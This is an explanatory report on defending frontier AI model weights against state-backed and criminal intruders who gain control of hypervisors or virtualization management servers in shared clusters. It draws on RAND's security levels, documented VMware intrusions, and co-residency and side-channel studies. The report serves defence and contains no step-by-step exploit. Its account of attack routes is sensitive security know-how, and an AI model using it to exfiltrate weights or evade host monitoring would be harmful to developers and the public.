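# Protecting AI Model Weights from Intruders in the Hypervisor of a Shared Cluster

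## Hypervisors, model weights and the attackers to plan for

A hypervisor is software that divides one physical server among several virtual machines, each of which runs its own operating system as though it had the hardware to itself. Cloud companies depend on hypervisors to rent out parts of their servers. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Developers of the most capable models usually keep the weights secret, yet many of those models run on rented or shared servers. Whoever controls a server's hypervisor can ordinarily read everything in its virtual machines' memory, so an intruder with that control can copy the weights without going through the developer's own software. State-backed groups have the most time and money for such an attempt.

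### Why a copy is enough

A language model converts text into numbers, puts them through many layers of multiplication, and converts the result back into text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training finds good values for them, at great expense. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model is cheap by comparison. According to RAND, a thief with the weights would need only computing power and the architecture, meaning the arrangement of the layers. RAND estimates that the computing power costs half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The architecture is hard to keep secret because many engineers have to know it, it is small enough to memorise, and a thief might work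 it out from the structure of the weights.

A thief who copies the weights leaves most of the developer's safeguards behind. The filters on questions and answers, the logs, the usage limits and the power to suspend accounts are all part of the service around the model, and the thief has no reason to rebuild them. Safety fine-tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, is copied too because it changes the weights. But Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, that whoever holds the weights can remove this training. The developer also cannot recall a stolen copy. RAND knew of at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently.

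In a conference abstract, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, predicted that within two to five years models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos will catch security bugs before software ships, and that a leak of such a model's weights would give the defenders' advantage to attackers "overnight" (Clinton, 2026). This is a forecast from someone whose employer sells such models. Still, the narrower point that a stolen copy works as well for the thief as for the owner seems hard to dispute.

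A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI in September 2026 documents a different kind of copying, in which six companies in China sent millions of queries to American models and used the answers to train their own. This technique, called distillation, produces an imitation of a model without access to its weights, so protecting the hypervisor won't prevent it.

### Host, guest and hypervisor

The host is the physical server together with its hypervisor, and a guest is a virtual machine running on it. *Security Recommendations for Server-based Hypervisor Platforms* (Chandramouli, 2018), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the standard description of how they fit together.

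Isolation between guests depends mainly on tables of memory addresses. A guest's operating system uses addresses that look like an ordinary computer's. For each guest, the hypervisor keeps a table that translates those addresses into real locations in the server's memory, usually with help from the processor. The guest cannot reach a location that is missing from its table. Devices need a separate check because a network card or a GPU (the type of chip that does most of an AI model's arithmetic) can read and write memory directly. A hardware unit called the IOMMU confines each device to the memory the hypervisor has assigned to it.

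All of this keeps guests apart from one another, but it doesn't protect a guest's memory from the hypervisor, which fills in the tables. Chandramouli explicitly assumes that everything inside a guest is untrusted, and that the isolating core of the hypervisor and the hardware under it are trusted. That makes sense for an operator worried about a rogue guest, but the owner of model weights also worries about an attack on the guest from the hypervisor.

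Administrators of a large cluster use central servers to start and pause guests, take snapshots of them, move them between hosts and install updates. Those servers, and the accounts and networks administrators use to access them, form the management plane. A tenant is a customer whose workloads run on a provider's machines, and co-residency means two tenants' workloads are on the same physical hardware.

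Suppose a developer has a model with one trillion parameters (individual weights), each stored as one byte, so the weights take up one terabyte (1 TB), or 1,000 gigabytes (GB). This size is realistic, because *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, puts the largest models at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. The developer serves the model from rented servers with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs each. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, give the usable memory of a B200 as 183 GB, which makes 1,464 GB per server. Spread evenly, the weights fill 125 GB on each GPU and leave 58 GB for the data of users' conversations.

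Because the whole model fits on one server, each server the developer adds to serve more users holds another complete copy. An intruder needs to control only one of these servers to steal the whole model, and can then run it on a single server of the same kind.

### From storage to GPU memory

The developer stores the weights encrypted. Commonly, one key encrypts the weights, and a second key, which stays inside a key management system, encrypts the first. Someone who copies the stored file, even an administrator of the storage service, can't read the weights without control of the key system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account at a cloud provider. That intruder could change the key system's access policy and decrypt the weights without compromising a hypervisor.

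When a server starts up, a loading program in the guest asks the key system to unlock the first key. In an ordinary deployment, valid credentials are enough. Confidential computing hides data from the host in hardware-protected areas called trusted execution environments (TEEs). It also requires the key system to first check a signed report from the hardware that identifies the hardware and the software it has started. This conditional handover is called key release. Without such protection, the key arrives in ordinary guest memory, where the hypervisor can read it.

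The loading program then decrypts the weights in the host's main memory. At this point, the developer's own administrators can read them if they have full rights inside the guest. According to Asad and Grunseid, any sufficiently privileged party outside the guest can too, and they list the hypervisor, the host's operating system, another tenant and someone with physical access to the machine. Another tenant is not normally given such privilege, however, and would first have to break the isolation between guests. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in confidential computing, but their description follows from how hypervisors manage memory and does not depend on their measurements.

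The weights travel from main memory to the GPUs over a connection called PCIe. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) notes that they are ordinarily unencrypted here too, so they are also exposed to anyone who can tamper with the server's hardware. They then stay in GPU memory for as long as the service runs, and the GPU reads them again for every token without altering them. A guest often gets its GPUs through an arrangement called passthrough, which improves speed and keeps other guests from using them. But the hypervisor assigns the GPUs and can reassign them, so passthrough alone does not protect the weights from whoever controls the host.

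Encryption at rest protects against a stolen disk or a stray copy of the file, and RAND includes a basic form of it even at its lowest security level. But a GPU has to multiply by the actual values of the weights, so something must decrypt them before the first user's question arrives. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on numbers while they stay encrypted, would remove the problem in principle, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that it was not mature enough for the scale and speed that AI models require.

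### Three routes to the hypervisor

An intruder can get hypervisor-level access through the management plane, from inside a guest, or through the provider's own staff or hardware. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) similarly lists cluster administrators, other tenants and cloud providers as the parties who could leak information about a model.

The management plane gives an intruder the widest reach. An intruder who has an administrator's credentials, or exploits a flaw in the management software, can do whatever an administrator can do to every host. The hypervisors will treat the commands as legitimate, and the isolation between guests does not have to fail. Chandramouli regards threats from the surrounding network and from web consoles as common to all server software and mostly leaves them to other NIST guidance. That division is reasonable, but it could lead a reader to underestimate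 this route, which state-backed intruders used to plant the BRICKSTORM backdoor on virtualization management servers.

In a VM escape, code inside a guest exploits a flaw in the hypervisor, or in one of the drivers through which guests use devices, to reach memory that belongs to the host or to other guests. Chandramouli identifies rogue guests as the source of threat unique to virtualization. On a shared host, the attacker may only need to rent a guest, provided that the cloud company happens to place it on the right machine. If the developer has the host to itself, the attacker must first break into one of the developer's guests, perhaps through a flaw in the software that serves the model. An escape normally gives the attacker access to a single host, but in the example cluster a single host holds all the weights.

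The provider's staff may not need to break in, because people who administer or repair the hosts already have much of the access an outsider must gain. A state can bribe or threaten such a person, or get its own candidate hired. Tampered hardware can also give an attacker this access. Providers do take measures against their own employees. Amazon, for example, designed its Nitro system to give its operators no access to customers' machines, and a third party has verified the design. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that outsiders find such promises difficult to check. NIST's guidance, written by Chandramouli, excludes physical access and assumes sound hardware, so a provider could follow every recommendation in it and still be vulnerable to these attacks.

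A developer's options for defending each route depend on who runs the hypervisor. Developers that own their servers, or rent them bare and install their own hypervisor, can lock down, patch and monitor the management plane themselves. They also decide who else, if anyone, has a guest on the hosts. If they rent, the provider's staff still have physical access to the machines. Other developers rent guests from a cloud provider that runs the hypervisor. Jain and colleagues describe these developers as keeping control of the software stack but giving up physical control of the servers and their connections. They also cannot patch the hypervisor or read the provider's management logs themselves, so they have to rely on contracts, outside audits or TEEs. Developers give up even more control with services such as Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, where the provider offers access to the model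 as its own service.

In the example cluster, the developer could rent servers and run its own hypervisor on them, or rent guests that run under the provider's hypervisor. The number and size of the copies of the weights are the same in both cases. The choice affects whose administrators an intruder has to impersonate and whether the developer could notice.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

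How much protection is enough depends on the attacker, and most discussion now uses the scale from RAND's 2024 report. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at weights, in nine categories that range from unpatched software to armed break-ins. They listed a vector if there was evidence of its use in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought its use likely soon, or if several reported uses that are not public. Attacks from several of these categories can reach the hypervisor. Stolen credentials can give access to the management plane, zero-days (flaws the vendor does not yet know about) can let an attacker escape a virtual machine, and bribery or a compromised supplier can provide a route through the cloud provider. RAND warns that extra investment against one category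 does not make up for gaps in another.

RAND also sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each class describes the resources behind one operation and includes the abilities of the classes below it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the scale from weights to the know-how behind them and keeps the classes unchanged.

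| Class | People and time | Budget | What they start with | Typical attackers | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some training, several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have fewer resources but real access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
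| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

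RAND defines each security level by the attacks a system is meant to stop. A system at SL1 can likely stop amateurs, one at SL2 most opportunistic professionals, one at SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and one at SL4 most standard operations by the leading cyber powers. RAND is more cautious about SL5, saying only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations. It also lists suggested measures for each level, but says these lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

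State-backed intruders belong to OC4 and OC5. The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. A developer of frontier models should probably treat OC4 as the minimum to plan for. Whether it also has to plan for OC5 depends on how badly a leading state wants its model, which the developer can only guess. Price is a poor guide to the threat at either level. RAND notes that a state may pay almost nothing extra for a flaw that would cost an ordinary criminal $500,000 to buy or develop, because the state has already paid for the capability and uses it many times.

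A cloud provider's administrator does not fit the classes well. The insiders in OC3 belong to the developer's organisation, so the developer can vet and monitor them. An administrator at the provider may have equal or better access to the hosts, but the developer cannot vet them. If a state recruits that administrator, the operation counts as OC4 or OC5, regardless of the administrator's own resources.

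The experts agreed much less about the top of the scale than about the bottom. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They disagreed most about side channels (leaks of information through timing, shared caches and other physical effects) and access to many zero-days, both of which bear directly on shared hosts. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have since drafted a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), although Thiergart had estimated a year earlier that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2.

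For this scale, RAND mostly assumed the attacker would be a foreign state stealing in secret. RAND expects protection to be significantly harder for organisations in countries whose own intelligence services have a history of domestic operations. A provider's data centre in such a country is exposed in the same way, which matters to anyone choosing where to rent.

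## What known intrusions into virtualization software show

Most public cases involve products from VMware, which Broadcom owns. VMware's hypervisor is ESXi, and its management server, vCenter, lets administrators control many ESXi hosts at once. Companies and government bodies run the two together in their own data centres. Investigators seldom name the victims, and typically report only the sector, some dates and what the intruders reached.

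### UNC3886

In September 2022 the security company Mandiant described malware that intruders had installed on ESXi hosts rather than in the guests. The intruders already had administrator rights on those hosts, and the malware let them run commands inside the guests and move files in and out. Mandiant called the group UNC3886 and knew of fewer than ten victims. It suspected espionage but had only low confidence in a link to China.

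By June 2023 Mandiant was more definite, calling UNC3886 a Chinese espionage group that mainly targeted defence, technology and telecommunications organisations in the United States and the Asia-Pacific region. The group had been using a flaw in VMware Tools, the helper software that runs inside guests, that let whoever controlled a host run commands in its guests without the guests' passwords. VMware patched the flaw that month. In January 2024 Mandiant reported that UNC3886 had also been exploiting a vCenter flaw since late 2021, about two years before VMware patched it. The group may have stayed in any one victim's systems for much less time than that.

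### BRICKSTORM

BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a hidden program that gives an intruder continuing remote access to a machine. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, September 2025) describes break-ins that Mandiant had been investigating since March at American organisations, most notably law firms and companies that sell software as an online service. The intruders went unnoticed for 393 days on average, according to *BRICKSTORM*, a summary by Larsen, one of the Google researchers. Google attributed the campaign to a group it then called UNC5221 and to closely related groups. It said they had a China "nexus", a looser claim than saying the Chinese government directs them. In Bloomberg Government's *‘Most Prevalent’ Chinese Hackers Target Tech, Law Firms* (2025), Mandiant's chief technology officer, Charles Carmakal, called UNC5221 "the most prevalent adversary in the US" of recent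 years. Although Mandiant sells help against such groups, it also sees more of these break-ins than most companies do.

CISA, NSA and Cyber Centre's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), a joint report by US and Canadian government agencies, describes the best-documented single victim. CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, had helped the organisation respond. The intruders were active on one of its web servers on April 11, 2024, but investigators could not establish how or when they first got in. The next day they reached an internal domain controller, a server that checks logins for a Windows network, and later copied its database of accounts. This gave them the credentials of an outside company that managed the victim's IT, which they used to move to the vCenter server and plant BRICKSTORM there. They also took cryptographic keys from a server that handles sign-ins to other services. Their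 access lasted almost 17 months, until at least September 3, 2025.

The three agencies assess that Chinese state-sponsored actors use BRICKSTORM, mainly against government bodies and the IT sector. Their attribution is firmer than Google's, though they name no particular group. CISA was still working out the full impact on the victim when it published.

The agencies also warn that an intruder who controls vCenter can clone a virtual machine, steal the snapshot and search it for passwords, and can create hidden virtual machines. A snapshot is a saved copy of a virtual machine's state at one moment, which administrators normally take so they can restore it if an update goes wrong. The agencies do not say that any of this happened at the victim from April 2024.

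CrowdStrike's *Unveiling WARP PANDA* describes break-ins that the security company identified in the summer of 2025 at American legal, technology and manufacturing organisations. The group behind them, which CrowdStrike named WARP PANDA, had been inside one victim's network since late 2023. The intruders used vCenter to clone domain controllers, probably to get at the account databases, and extracted data from snapshots of running guests. CrowdStrike also found two new implants, one for ESXi hosts and one for guests, that could communicate with each other without using the ordinary network. In at least one intrusion, the group got into the email accounts of employees whose work touched on Chinese government interests. CrowdStrike considers the group's operations "likely" to serve Chinese intelligence needs.

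CrowdStrike reports that WARP PANDA also took data from virtual machine disks on a non-ESXi, Linux-based hypervisor. The company gives no further details, but the group's skills evidently aren't limited to VMware.

In February 2026, Ukhanov, Sislo and colleagues (2026) reported in *From BRICKSTORM to GRIMBOLT* that a suspected Chinese group, UNC6201, had been exploiting a flaw in Dell's RecoverPoint for Virtual Machines since at least mid-2024. RecoverPoint keeps copies of virtual machines for disaster recovery. The group then moved from RecoverPoint into VMware systems. In September 2025 it replaced some of its BRICKSTORM programs with a newer backdoor, and the researchers could not tell whether it had planned the change or was reacting to investigators. Dell has since released a fix.

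### Two more flaws in 2026

The ESXi flaw catalogued as CVE-2026-41709 has a severity score of only 2.7 out of 10. An attacker needs administrator rights to use it, and it only keeps certain operations out of the logs. Even so, WARP PANDA exploited it against the American legal sector in early 2026, as CrowdStrike disclosed in October. The Hacker News' *China-Linked Hackers Exploited VMware ESX Zero-Day to Reduce Audit Trail Visibility* (2026) reports that Broadcom released a fix in July, and that CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited flaws on October 28 and gave federal agencies until November 11 to install the fix.

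Arghire (2026), in *Chinese Hackers Quietly Used Low-Severity ESXi Logging Flaw as Zero-Day*, highlights that hackers exploited the flaw despite its low severity rating. The rating reflects what the flaw does on its own, and an organisation that patches in order of severity would reach it late. But an intruder who already controls a host gains a lot if the host doesn't record what they do. The Hacker News does not report how many victims there were, how long the intruders stayed, or what they took.

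The second flaw, CVE-2026-123890, scores 9.8 and let anyone who could reach a vCenter server over the network open an administrator's session without a password. On November 19, 2026, the day Broadcom released a patch, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARMORY CASTLE Exploits vSphere* (2026) attributed attacks using the flaw to ARMORY CASTLE, a "suspected PRC-nexus" group. Markovic (2026), in *VMware vCenter zero-day exploited for months before patch (CVE-2026-123890)*, reports that the exploitation began by early September and notes that Broadcom's advisory does not mention it.

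Google's researchers reconstructed one of the intrusions in detail. The group got in through another zero-day, in BeyondTrust Remote Support, a product that lets technicians control computers remotely. It then took over the vCenter server and copied the database that holds the key for signing login tokens. With that key, an intruder can impersonate any user and bypass multi-factor authentication. The group also reached an ESXi host and took the account database from a Windows guest's disk. Google believes the group probably sent the files out through the BeyondTrust appliance.

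Antipov (2026), in *Сам себе начальник, сам себе охрана. Хакеры обманули систему доверия VMware*, an article for the Russian site SecurityLab, reports that the victim's server already had the July patch for a different vCenter flaw that also let attackers in without a password. The exploit tool carries a build date of July 13, four months before the November patch. Such dates are easy to change, but Mandiant has other evidence that the group knew of the flaw before the end of July. Antipov also points out that the November patch does not remove accounts the intruders have created or invalidate the stolen keys, so a victim has to do both separately.

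In *Chinese espionage group targets critical flaw in VMware vCenter*, Jones (2026) cites a Google analyst who said that a small number of organisations were confirmed victims and that she expected there were more. Antipov does not give the victim's sector in the reconstructed case or say how long the intruder stayed. CISA listed the flaw on November 20 with a deadline of November 23, according to *CVE-2026-123890* (2026), a page by the security company Intruder. That allowed three days, compared with two weeks for the logging flaw.

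In none of these accounts, from UNC3886 onwards, did the intruders need a VM escape. They stole credentials or exploited the management software instead.

### How many groups are there?

ARMORY CASTLE is Google's new name for UNC5221. It is less clear whether WARP PANDA is also the same group. CrowdStrike introduced WARP PANDA as a newly identified group and did not equate it with UNC5221. However, *WARP PANDA deployed BRICKSTORM backdoor via VMware vCenter and ESXi*, an advisory from Singapore's media and telecommunications regulator, IMDA, lists UNC5221 as another name for WARP PANDA. The Hacker News also lists UNC5221, along with Clay Typhoon and VerdantBamboo.

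| Name | Who uses it | Stated link to China | Relation to the other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNC3886 | Mandiant | Low confidence in 2022, definite by 2023 | A separate group |
| UNC5221, now ARMORY CASTLE | Google and Mandiant | Suspected | The same group under an old and a new name |
| WARP PANDA | CrowdStrike | China nexus, likely serving state intelligence needs | IMDA and The Hacker News equate it with UNC5221 |
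| UNC6201 | Google and Mandiant | Suspected | Overlaps with UNC5221, but Google keeps them apart |
| No group name | CISA, NSA and Cyber Centre | State-sponsored, in the agencies' assessment | Covers whoever uses BRICKSTORM |

The groupings differ because each company works from the intrusions it has seen and sorts them by the attackers' malware, servers and habits. CrowdStrike has seen only WARP PANDA use BRICKSTORM, but acknowledges reports that several related groups may share the malware. Google has seen both UNC5221 and UNC6201 use it. If several groups do share BRICKSTORM, finding it on a server is not enough to identify who put it there.

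This makes the cases hard to count. The same victim could appear in reports from Google, CrowdStrike and CISA without readers being able to tell, so adding their cases together could count some victims more than once. Larsen's average of 393 days also covers several related groups. For planning a defence, the exact grouping probably matters less than the attackers' level of skill. Google's researchers took the two zero-days and the custom tools in the ARMORY CASTLE case as signs that the attackers had considerable resources and knew the targeted products well. On RAND's scale, that looks like OC4, the class of leading state-sponsored groups.

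### Criminals on the host

Ransomware gangs have attacked ESXi hosts for years, mostly because encrypting one host disables many virtual machines at once. In *GhostFrame*, Stowe and Plude (2026) of the security company Recorded Future describe a newer tool, a control panel and implant for ESXi hosts that a group called TAG-218 has used. The group's operations overlap with those of the Settra ransomware, and Stowe and Plude link GhostFrame to crime rather than to a state.

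To use GhostFrame, an operator must already have full administrator rights on the host. The operator can then use one web page to list the guests, take snapshots of them, view their screens and extract Windows passwords from their disks or saved copies of their memory. If an administrator turns the host's firewall back on, the implant switches it off again within seconds. Stowe and Plude worked out many of these functions from the panel's recovered code, so their account is better evidence of what the tool offers than of what TAG-218 has done with it. They do not report the victims' sectors or how long the intruders stayed.

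The ability to read guest memory matters most for model weights. Hypervisors have always had this ability, but now a criminal group has it as a menu option. The feature looks for passwords, and nothing in the account suggests that it can recover anything from a GPU. Still, even a developer that hopes only to stop criminal syndicates, which is RAND's SL3, can no longer put off securing the hypervisor.

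It can also be hard to tell criminal intruders from state-backed ones. In August 2026, attackers exploited another vCenter flaw, CVE-2026-59310, five days after Broadcom disclosed it, according to *vCenter Flaw Exploited Just Five Days After Disclosure* (Mascellino, 2026). The attack ended in ransomware, but a news summary, China Money Network's *Suspected China APT Behind VMware Exploitation* (2026), attributes it to a suspected Chinese state-linked group. Although the summary is weak evidence for that link, a victim whose machines are encrypted should still not assume that the intruders wanted only money.

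### Why intruders stay so long

The management server attracts intruders partly because it gives them access to every host and guest. An intruder who wants a database, a mailbox and a file server can reach all three from there, without breaking into each one separately and risking detection each time.

Few defenders monitor the virtualization layer. Companies rely heavily on endpoint detection and response (EDR), security software that runs inside an operating system and watches for suspicious behaviour. Larsen attributes the intruders' long stays to the fact that network appliances and VMware systems often can't run EDR. EDR inside a guest can't detect an intruder copying the guest's disk from the host, because the copying runs no program in the guest. *vSphere and BRICKSTORM Malware* (Carrera, 2026), a Mandiant guide for defenders, describes intruders at this layer as operating "beneath"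 the systems they target.

Defenders are left with the logs of the hosts and of vCenter itself, and the intruders tamper with those too. WARP PANDA cleared logs and altered the dates on files. It also created virtual machines that did not appear in vCenter's inventory and shut them down after use. The logging flaw gave the group a way to keep some operations from being recorded. BRICKSTORM disguises its traffic as ordinary web traffic and reinstalls itself if something disrupts it.

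Long intrusions are harder to investigate. CISA could date the first known activity at the victim organization to the day, but could not determine how the intruders had reached the web server. A victim that doesn't know how an intruder got in can't be sure it has blocked that route.

The 393-day average covers only intrusions that somebody eventually found. It leaves out intruders who are still inside or who left unnoticed, so the true average could be longer. It could also be shorter, if Mandiant's clients tend to call for help with the worst cases. A developer that puts a new model on the same hosts every four months would expose about three models to an intruder who stayed 393 days.

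### Has anyone stolen model weights this way?

No theft of model weights through a hypervisor or its management servers appears to have been publicly confirmed. The accounts of the intrusions above mention passwords, keys, email and documents, but not weights. The best-known leak of weights, from Meta's LLaMA in 2023, happened after Meta gave copies to approved researchers and did not involve a hypervisor.

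That absence is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened. Most of the victims are unnamed, and some are technology companies. Investigators often can't determine everything that intruders copied over a year or more, especially when hosts' logs are missing. A developer that discovered such a theft might also prefer not to announce it.

There are good reasons to treat these intrusions as a warning. State-linked groups have repeatedly gained control that would expose weights, and have kept it for a year or more. Google reports that the intruders in the 2025 BRICKSTORM campaign targeted victims' intellectual property, potentially including source code and development documents, which could help them find new flaws in the victims' products. A group that will spend a year inside a software company for its source code would presumably want the weights of a leading model. The credentials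 these groups collect may also be enough to unlock encrypted weights.

These intrusions may be a poor guide to the risk at large clouds, which mostly do not run their AI servers on VMware. Amazon's and Google's hypervisors derive from KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, and Microsoft's Azure uses a version of its own Hyper-V. KVM has had flaws of its own. Anyone can buy a copy of vCenter and study it for as long as they like, but the software a large cloud uses to manage its hosts is not for sale, and an exploit for a vCenter flaw does not work against it. Large clouds also employ large security teams, while many of the companies in these cases probably had nobody watching their hosts.

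The data these intruders stole also differs from model weights. They mostly took files from disks, and an account database is tiny next to the terabyte of weights in the example cluster. No public account describes an intruder copying GPU memory, where the weights sit while in use, or moving a terabyte out of a network unnoticed. Someone stealing weights would have to do things these groups have not been seen to do, though the groups may never have had a reason to.

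The difference in products seems the stronger of these two objections, but every large cloud still has central systems that control its hosts, and staff and keys that those systems trust. In 2023 Microsoft disclosed that a China-based group had used a stolen signing key to forge access tokens and read customers' email, including that of US government agencies. That attack did not touch a hypervisor, but it shows that a state-linked group can obtain a key on which a large cloud's customers depend, much as ARMORY CASTLE did with vCenter. It's also unclear how many intrusions into the clouds' own hypervisors would become public. VMware's customers call in companies such as Mandiant, which publish what they find, while a cloud provider can investigate its own hosts and keep the results private.

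How much these cases should worry a developer therefore depends on its setup. If it runs its own cluster under VMware, they are direct evidence about the software it uses and the groups it faces, and it should expect a serious attempt on its management servers. If it builds its own management plane from other software, these flaws don't apply, but stolen credentials and unmonitored hosts are just as possible. A developer that rents virtual machines from a large cloud can learn little from these cases about how likely that provider's hypervisor is to be compromised. But it may still run vCenter in its own offices, and an intruder there could find the passwords of the people who administer its cloud account.

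## Deciding whether to share machines with other customers

A developer that rents computing power has to decide how much of each machine to rent. On a shared host, the provider runs other customers' guests beside the developer's. A dedicated host runs only one customer's guests, though the provider still supplies and controls the hypervisor. A bare-metal server comes without the provider's hypervisor, so the developer installs its own or does without one. A developer can also leave the provider and put its servers in a facility it controls.

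Moving from a shared host to a dedicated one keeps other tenants off the machine. Bigger moves than this mostly change whose administrators, software and hardware the developer has to trust.

### What each choice closes

On a shared host, an intruder can reach the hypervisor by all three routes: through the management plane, from inside a guest, or through the provider's staff or hardware. Sharing is also the cheapest option and the easiest to scale up and down. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, warns that operators who share hardware among tenants have to account for both VM escapes and side channels.

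The size of that risk depends on the provider. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes fairly strict separation. Most guests keep their own processor cores and memory for as long as they run, and two customers never use one core at the same time. On the cheaper "burstable" types, two customers' guests may use a core one after the other, and the hypervisor clears what the first left behind. Some guests share the last-level cache, which is fast memory that serves many cores. A customer can avoid this by renting a large enough guest, which on a typical Intel server with two processors means half the machine. This is a useful compromise for a developer that can't get dedicated hosts.

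A dedicated host prevents attacks on the hypervisor from other customers' virtual machines, but an attacker who gets into one of the developer's own virtual machines can still try to escape from it.

Dedicated hosts do not protect against a compromised provider or management plane. AWS and Google both told Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues (*Rain*) that their single-customer machines use the same hardware and software as their shared ones and differ only in which guests they accept. An intruder who controls the management plane therefore has the same power over both kinds of host. AWS's limits on its own operators also apply to both.

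The surcharge for a dedicated host is modest. Google, for instance, has charged 10% on top of its processor and memory prices. But the developer pays for the whole host even when it is half empty, and has fewer machines to fall back on when one fails.

In the example cluster, a guest with all eight GPUs takes up practically the whole server, so the provider has little left to rent to anyone else. For little extra money, a dedicated host guarantees that no other customer shares the server. Dedicated hosts add more protection for the small guests around the model. The login service, the system that builds the developer's software and the program that requests decryption keys each need only a few cores, so by default they share hosts with other customers.

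A bare-metal server has no provider hypervisor through which an intruder could read guest memory. The provider's staff still have physical access, and they can usually run the server remotely through its baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the main board that Guo and Tomlinson treat as a threat in its own right. Earlier customers are a risk too. In 2019 the security company Eclypsium rented a bare-metal server from IBM's cloud, altered this controller's firmware, and found the change still there after IBM had taken the server back. IBM then began rewriting the firmware between customers.

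A bare-metal server often costs about as much per hour as the largest virtual machine on the same hardware. Most of the extra expense of bare metal is labour, because the developer has to patch and monitor the hypervisor and its management servers. Running the model without a hypervisor avoids this work, but anyone with full rights on the server's operating system can then read the weights.

With a separate facility, the developer no longer relies on the provider's staff and management plane, but it relies on its own employees, contractors and hardware suppliers instead. Many of the organisations in the BRICKSTORM cases ran their own VMware servers, and this did not protect them. A separate facility also costs far more. One server with eight B200 GPUs costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, a new building can take more than a year, and the developer can't hand servers back when demand falls.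 The benefit is that the developer decides who may enter the building and touch the machines, which matters a great deal against RAND's OC4 and OC5 attackers.

### Can an attacker choose its neighbour?

A spy who wants one particular developer's secrets gains little from sharing a host with a random customer. In *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (2009), Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues tested whether a tenant of Amazon's EC2 cloud could arrange to share hardware with a chosen target, using their own virtual machines as the targets. By working out how internal network addresses related to physical location, they reached the target's host about 40% of the time, for a few dollars in rent.

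Amazon later moved customers onto private networks, which made such address maps useless. *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-Tenant Public Clouds* (Varadarajan et al., 2015) tested Amazon, Google and Microsoft with several customer accounts and found that co-residency was still achievable, with a success rate about ten times what a placement policy designed for security would have allowed.

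*Repttack* (2021) studied schedulers that assign jobs to machines based on the hardware each customer requests. In a simulated cluster and a real one, one attacking job shared a machine with its target up to 50% of the time, and using five jobs raised that to as much as 80%. A large commercial cloud has many more machines than a test cluster, so the rates there may be lower.

An attacker on the same machine must also be able to learn something about the victim's data. *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* (2024) tested this on Google's Cloud Run, a service where customers supply a program and Google decides where to run it. From another container on the same host, the researchers recovered a median of 81% of the secret bits used to make a digital signature, in 19 seconds on average. The victim ran signing code with a known weakness, so the result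 is little guide to how well-written cryptography would fare, but it does show that the noise of a busy cloud offers little protection.

Providers have responded mainly by giving guests separate cores and caches, which makes co-residency less useful to an attacker, and by selling dedicated hosts to customers who want to avoid it. Co-residency is still possible, and an OC4 group with a budget of up to $10 million can afford to rent many guests. A developer should probably assume that such a group will sometimes share a machine with one of the developer's small guests. These studies used ordinary guests and containers, so they are weaker evidence about eight-GPU servers.

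### Leaks between guests in 2025 and 2026

To save time, a processor predicts which instructions come next and starts running them early. It discards the work if the prediction was wrong, but traces stay in its caches, and another program can detect them by timing its own memory accesses. Researchers have found many leaks of this kind since Spectre, the first well-known one, in 2018. The usual fixes clear or separate the processor's predictions and caches when it switches between programs that shouldn't see each other's data.

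VMScape, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich published in September 2025, lets a guest influence branch predictions in the host. Their abstract, as reproduced by Semiconductor Engineering, names AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors and Intel's Coffee Lake. The Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* page has a longer list that includes some Skylake and Cascade Lake processors and most Intel generations from Alder Lake onwards, so buying recent hardware does not guarantee protection. On a Zen 4 machine, the researchers' guest read 32 bytes per second from the memory of QEMU, a program on the host that provides guests with virtual devices. That memory can contain disk encryption keys. But each guest normally has its own QEMU process, so this is a weaker result than reading a neighbour's memory directly.

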